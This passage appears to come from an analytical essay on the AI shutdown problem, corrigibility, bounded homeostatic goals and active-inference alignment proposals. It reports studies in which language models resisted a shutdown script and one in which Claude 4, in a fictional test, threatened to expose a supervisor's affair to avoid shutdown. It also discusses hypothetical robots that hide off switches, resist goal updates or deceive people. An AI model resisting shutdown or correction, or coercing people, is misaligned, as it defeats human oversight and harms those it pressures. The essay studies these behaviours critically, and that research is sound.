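| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
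| 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The robot hides the button if the penalty for being off is 10, and switches itself off if the penalty is 0. A designer might choose 0 because a robot that is off uses no charge and bothers nobody. The robot is indifferent only if staying on and being off score exactly the same, and a week of bad ratings would upset that balance.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes nearly the opposite design. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which it is uncertain about at first and learns about from what people do. If its owner reaches for the off switch, the robot has evidence that she prefers it off. The care robot is not uncertain about its need for charge, and its owner's behaviour is not evidence about that need.

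Thorstad suggests another solution, which is to make some of the robot's preferences conditional rather than unconditional. His dog wants to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he asks. A designer could likewise make the robot's preference for charge lapse whenever someone asks it to shut down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) treats this kind of cooperation, called corrigibility, as a more realistic target than specifying all human values. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked and has no incentive to press its own shutdown button. Thorstad warns that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem make agents perform worse. This loss of performance is easier to justify when designers have given the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

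However, an off switch becomes less useful the more closely a machine resembles an organism, because a designer can cancel a preference but not a physical need. The care robot can be switched off for a weekend and restarted on Monday. A machine that was autonomous in the enactive sense would have to keep rebuilding its own parts, and it might fall apart while it was off. Switching it off would then be closer to killing it than to pausing it, and people might hesitate to do so even if the machine did not resist.

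Some researchers nevertheless propose giving AI systems internal needs as a safety measure. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) argues that AI models that represent internal states may be less indifferent to other people. It suggests testing them in simulations where they must keep variables such as energy stable by resting or finding food, even when this conflicts with their assigned task. A model that did well would be good at putting its own condition before its instructions, which is roughly what researchers working on shutdown are trying to avoid.

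### Goals that can be satisfied

The best safety argument for giving an agent needs is that they can be satisfied. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible always has a reason to make one more. The care robot gains nothing from raising its charge from 70 to 80 percent, or from flattering a man who already rates it an 8. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that bounded goals reduce the incentive for extreme actions because less is at stake. Muraven makes a similar point about people, who rarely pursue one goal to the exclusion of all others. He thinks this is partly because competing goals get harder to suppress the longer people suppress them, and he would build the same fatigue into machines.

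In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025) complain that safety researchers have discussed this idea very little. To test whether agents can learn such goals, Pihlakas built a set of small grid worlds with an area of five squares by five to move around in. In one, the agent scores points for food without limit. In others, it loses points whenever its food level, or its food and drink levels, are too low or too high. He compared agents that moved at random, agents that followed hand-written rules, several standard reinforcement learners and the language model GPT-4o-mini. The learners trained for about a million steps. These are average scores on layouts that changed between episodes, using the best of three versions of each learner:

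| Task | Random | DQN | PPO | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 9.46 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink in range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Eat without exhausting the supply | 9.04 | 1.91 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |

DQN, a learning agent, was almost perfect at eating as much as possible, but did no better than random movement when it had to stop once it had eaten enough. The hand-written rules show that the task was possible. The averages do not distinguish agents that overate from agents that starved. Pihlakas could also afford only one trial of GPT-4o-mini per task.

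These results concern whether agents can learn bounded goals, not whether bounded goals make them safe. The last row of the table does bear on safety, and the result is discouraging, because it shows that an agent can regulate its own condition and still ruin its surroundings. The agent with hand-written rules kept its own needs in range very well, but it did worse than random movement at preserving the food supply. The random agent took a while to find the food, which gave the food time to spread.

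In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and gave two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, only the numbers. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add to a variable, which also drifted at random, to keep it near a target. Both models mostly succeeded with one variable. With two independent variables, they often did well for a while and then kept increasing one far beyond its target.

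In the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose show, GPT-4o-mini added 325 units at step 99 to a variable that was already more than 10,000 above its target. Under their scoring rule, this earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for overshooting. The behaviour they wanted would also have scored best, so the model was not exploiting a loophole. They selected clear failures and report no overall rate, so the runs do not show how common this was.

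#### Wanting to be sure

An agent that can keep to its limits may still seek ever more certainty that it will stay within them. If the care robot loses 1,000 points for failing to stay charged, raising its chance of success from 99 to 99.9 percent adds 9 points to its expected score, and raising it again to 99.99 percent adds 0.9. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the robot might go on stockpiling batteries and guarding its socket.

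The designer could penalize the robot for effort, so that it would stop when the next precaution took more effort than it was worth. But the robot could then order a second robot to guard the socket, which would take the first one little effort. A defender of bounded goals can reply that the guard would probably disturb something else the first robot cares about, such as the man's approval, but this holds only if the designer has included the right needs.

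Active inference has an unexpected advantage here, because the risk term rewards an agent for matching its preferences, not for exceeding them. If the preferred probability of being charged is 0.99, a plan that achieves exactly 99 percent has zero risk, while one that achieves 99.9 percent has a risk of 0.007 nats. On this term alone, the robot would choose the first plan, even though the second is safer. But the standard score also includes ambiguity, which a more reliable sensor always reduces. Raising the charge sensor's accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent lowers ambiguity from 0.056 nats to 0.008. The robot might therefore leave the socket unguarded but keep buying more accurate sensors.

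### Changing the need instead of meeting it

The robot could also lower its standards, like a forager that comes to prefer less food when food is scarce. If the man usually gives it a 5, a preferred range of 4 to 6 would remove the penalty.

A robot that plans would not normally choose this change, because it scores plans by its current preferences. It predicts that the ratings would still be 5 afterward, which is just as bad by those preferences. Similarly, few parents would take a pill that made them stop caring about their children, even though it would spare them a lot of worry. The exception is a planner that predicts its future penalties instead of future ratings, because lowering the range would reduce those penalties.

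Preferences learned by counting have no such protection. A robot that both plans and learns in this way could lower its standards overnight when it updates its counts, even after refusing to lower them all day.

Muraven recommends a feedback system that is hard for the agent to ignore, and hard to change or replace with other experiences. He compares tampering with it to long-term drug use. But resistance to change also makes mistakes harder to correct. The designer might realise that the robot should insist on the walks, and want to remove its need for approval. The robot scores plans by its present preferences, which stops it from corrupting its needs. It predicts ratings of 5 after the update, and its present preferences penalise those ratings, so it also has a reason to stop her from making the update.

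Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, follow Ashby in proposing to separate the two jobs for agents built on language models. A fast loop keeps the agent on its current goal, and a slow loop revises the goal if the agent persistently fails to stay on course. They argue that mixing the two makes an agent either too rigid or prone to uncontrolled drift. The separation is sensible, but the care robot with ratings of 5 is persistently failing, so the slow loop would revise its goal just when lowering the standard is most convenient. In their proposal, the slow loop can ask a human overseer for clarification. For needs, the overseer should probably also make the decision, which again limits what the agent can choose.

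The designer also cannot always rely on checking an agent after it has changed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent is still safe after a hack has altered it. Designers can still check an agent's safety over a limited number of steps.

### What active inference researchers propose

Some researchers think active inference could make agents safer because it represents beliefs and preferences in the same model. Some of their proposals establish more than others.

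In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) envision advanced AI over the next decade and beyond as a network of people, robots and sensors that share beliefs, rather than a single superintelligent machine. Each system would have explicit beliefs about the world, and the members would share parts of their models in a common modelling language. The white paper draws on established mathematics for how one agent updates its beliefs, but it only suggests that such a network would come to share goals. Agents with the same beliefs can still have conflicting goals, as when two delivery robots from rival companies share a perfect map of a building but compete for its only charger.

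*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent might take on someone else's goals. The agent would learn the other person's generative model, which in active inference contains that person's preferences, and then act to fulfil them. The agent would also have a reason to ask questions when it was unsure, because expected free energy rewards information. The paper defines a person's well-being as the log probability that the person's own model gives to what happens to them, and harm as the negative of that.

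This definition has the old problem of treating what a person expects as what he wants. Suppose a lonely man has learned to expect company on only one day in ten. By this measure, a day alone harms him by 0.11 nats and a visit by 2.30, so a robot designed to protect him would keep visitors away. Da Costa and colleagues could reply that his model also contains a deep expectation of company, which his recent experience has not changed. The robot would then have to work out which of his expectations are wishes, and the definition gives it no way to do so.

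As an illustration, Da Costa and colleagues sketch how a robot could follow Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which it must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Only the first law is built into the robot's preferences, as a probability distribution that makes low harm more probable than high harm. The robot would learn to obey because disobedience tends to cause harm, and to protect itself because it has to exist in order to help. This is a better basis for self-preservation than a built-in need, since the robot would lose its reason to protect itself if its existence did more harm than good, but the robot itself would judge whether that was the case. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that it might override explicit orders for a person's own good, or deceive people, and they suggest limiting what it can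 do until it understands people well enough.

The formula can also lead a robot to choose the more dangerous of two actions. If the robot's preferred probability of no harm is 0.99, an action that is certain to be harmless has a risk of 0.01, while an action with a 1 percent chance of harm has a risk of zero. If the two are equally ambiguous, the robot chooses the second. The same property stops the care robot from guarding its socket for ever, but here it is a serious fault. A stronger preference for no harm reduces the chance of harm that the robot favours but does not eliminate it.

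Da Costa and colleagues present this as conceptual work and report no experiments on alignment. They cite AXIOM as evidence that agents can learn the structure of a world, but AXIOM learned about bouncing balls. They say the ability to represent other agents with different models still has to be developed. They also say that understanding people does not make an agent kind, because a manipulator needs that understanding too.

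#### Would agency emerge in training?

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, addresses a different worry, that training could produce a system with its own goals, called a mesa-optimiser, inside a model built for something else. Kapelko defines agency by a weighted sum of curiosity, empowerment and a term for any inner optimisers, then matches curiosity and empowerment to six goals that would be useful to almost any agent. For example, acquiring resources counts as empowerment, and self-preservation counts as both. Kapelko concludes that agency is likely to emerge spontaneously when people train large modern models.

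The argument does not support that conclusion. It relies on results about how large a network must be to approximate a smooth function, but a network's ability to represent a goal does not make training likely to produce it. The argument also requires the agency function to be smooth, but empowerment involves taking a maximum, which can create sharp corners even when everything inside it is smooth (the larger of x and −x has one at zero). Another problem is that the formula adds empowerment to a quantity that the agent minimises, so the agent would try to have as little control as possible unless empowerment had a negative weight.

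Kapelko also proposes measuring agency by how close a system's reward function is to that of an ideal agent. The idea could be useful, but applying it would first require working out what reward function a trained model is in effect pursuing, which is most of the problem. The paper includes no experiments, and Kapelko matches goals with curiosity and empowerment by judgement.

### Do language-model agents have goals of their own?

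The most capable AI agents in use are built on language models and get their goals from training and instructions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy as its capacity to act without external direction or control, which usually comes from a person or group. By this measure, an agent that writes software alone for a day is highly autonomous, even though someone else chose the task.

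Experiments on shutdown are the most relevant evidence that such agents might want to preserve themselves. Thorstad reviews a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. The researchers then told the models to comply:

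| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Shutdown takes priority over literally any other instruction | | | 2% |

Thorstad thinks the original result is unsurprising, because the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He adds that most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen. That is a fair point about the results after the instruction, but without the instruction all three of the most capable models resisted.

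A follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind is more informative about motive. When they expanded the strengthened instructions to explain how to shut down, the three models they tested stopped resisting. The models also did not resist when told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model that valued its own survival should have objected more strongly to permanent replacement than to an unexplained interruption, so these models seem to have been protecting the task.

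Thorstad also discusses a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This alarming behaviour is evidence that a model may resist shutdown in some situations without being told to. It does not by itself show whether the model valued its existence, was protecting an assigned goal or was continuing a story as such stories usually go. As Shea argues, behaviour that nobody intended need not come from the machine's own purpose.

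An agent that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths problems is just as hard to stop as one that does so to preserve itself, but the reason for the resistance affects the remedy. Clear instructions worked on models that were protecting a task, and they might not work on an agent built to keep itself running.

Goal drift raises a similar question about motive. Wang and colleagues describe how a long-running agent's original task can lose influence as observations and error messages accumulate, until the agent mostly keeps its latest steps consistent with one another. They suggest repeating the task at intervals and monitoring for departures from it, but they do not measure how often drift occurs or whether this stops it. An agent that has merely lost track should return to the task when reminded of it, but one that has formed a new goal might keep pursuing that goal.

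The runaway models in *BioBlue* at first appear to be the second kind, because every prompt repeated the rules and reported the penalties. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models tend to copy their own recent actions or default to maximising whatever earns points. Each prompt also contained the whole history of the run, which the models did not need for the task. Rerunning the task without that history would help to separate these explanations, because the models would have no earlier actions to copy.
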